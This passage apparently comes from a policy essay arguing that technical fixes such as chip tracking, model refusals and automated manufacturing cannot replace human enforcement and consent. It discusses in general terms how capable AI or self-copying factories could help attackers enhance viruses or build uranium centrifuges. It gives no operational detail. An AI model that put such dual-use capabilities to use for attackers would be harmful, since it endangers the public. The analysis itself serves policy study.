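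Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "tame" technical problems, which have clear criteria for success, from "wicked" ones, which keep changing as people respond to each solution. Some of their examples show where a design stops being enough:

| Goal | Technical part | What people must keep doing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI chips from terrorists | Update chips so that they report their location | Enforce export controls and report suspicious shipments |
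| Prevent malicious use of AI | Train models to refuse harmful requests | Coordinate among countries and check who the customers are |
| Protect AI companies' secrets | Repair known flaws in their computers | Guard against disloyal employees |

A STEM AI might solve everything in the middle column, but most of the enforcement is in the right-hand column, and better tools do not give anyone the authority to use them. A working command to delete the PlugX malware already existed, but the FBI still needed warrants to use it. Some proposals would avoid the need for consent by having an AI developer use its lead to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI in one decisive act, though Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to sabotage any such attempt.

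The restriction would not keep the AI from helping attackers either. A system with enough knowledge of viruses to design a vaccine could probably also help someone make a virus more dangerous. To prevent this, its developer would have to keep the model private and publish only selected designs, and the protection would last only until someone released an equally capable model.

### If machines could make almost anything

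Cheap automated manufacturing would also let one government supply most of a defense that now requires purchases by nearly two hundred. At $20 each, reusable respirators for eight billion people would cost $160 billion. If automated factories cut the price to $2, the total would fall to $16 billion, which one rich government could pay. That government could then send respirators to every household on earth that would accept them, although other governments could still stop the shipments at the border.

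Equipment that has to be installed in buildings would benefit less. Suppose the five-year refit consists of 6 months of design, 24 months of manufacturing and installation, and 30 months of safety trials and official approval. If AI and robots reduced the first two stages to almost nothing, the refit would still take 30 months. With a six-month lag, that would leave 24 months of exposure. Better simulations might shorten the trials, but studying how years of ultraviolet light affect human eyes would still take years. Building owners could also refuse to let the robots in.

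Attackers could use the same factories. If one machine could make uranium centrifuges from ordinary metal and another could assemble and run them, a small group would no longer have to steal its bomb material. Governments could then no longer prevent nuclear terrorism mainly by guarding existing stocks. They would have to control uranium ore or the machines themselves.

Manufacturers could put locks on general-purpose machines, like the screening built into new DNA synthesizers, but the locks would again depend on every manufacturer installing them and owners not removing them. If the machines could copy themselves, a single unlocked machine could supply everyone who wanted one.
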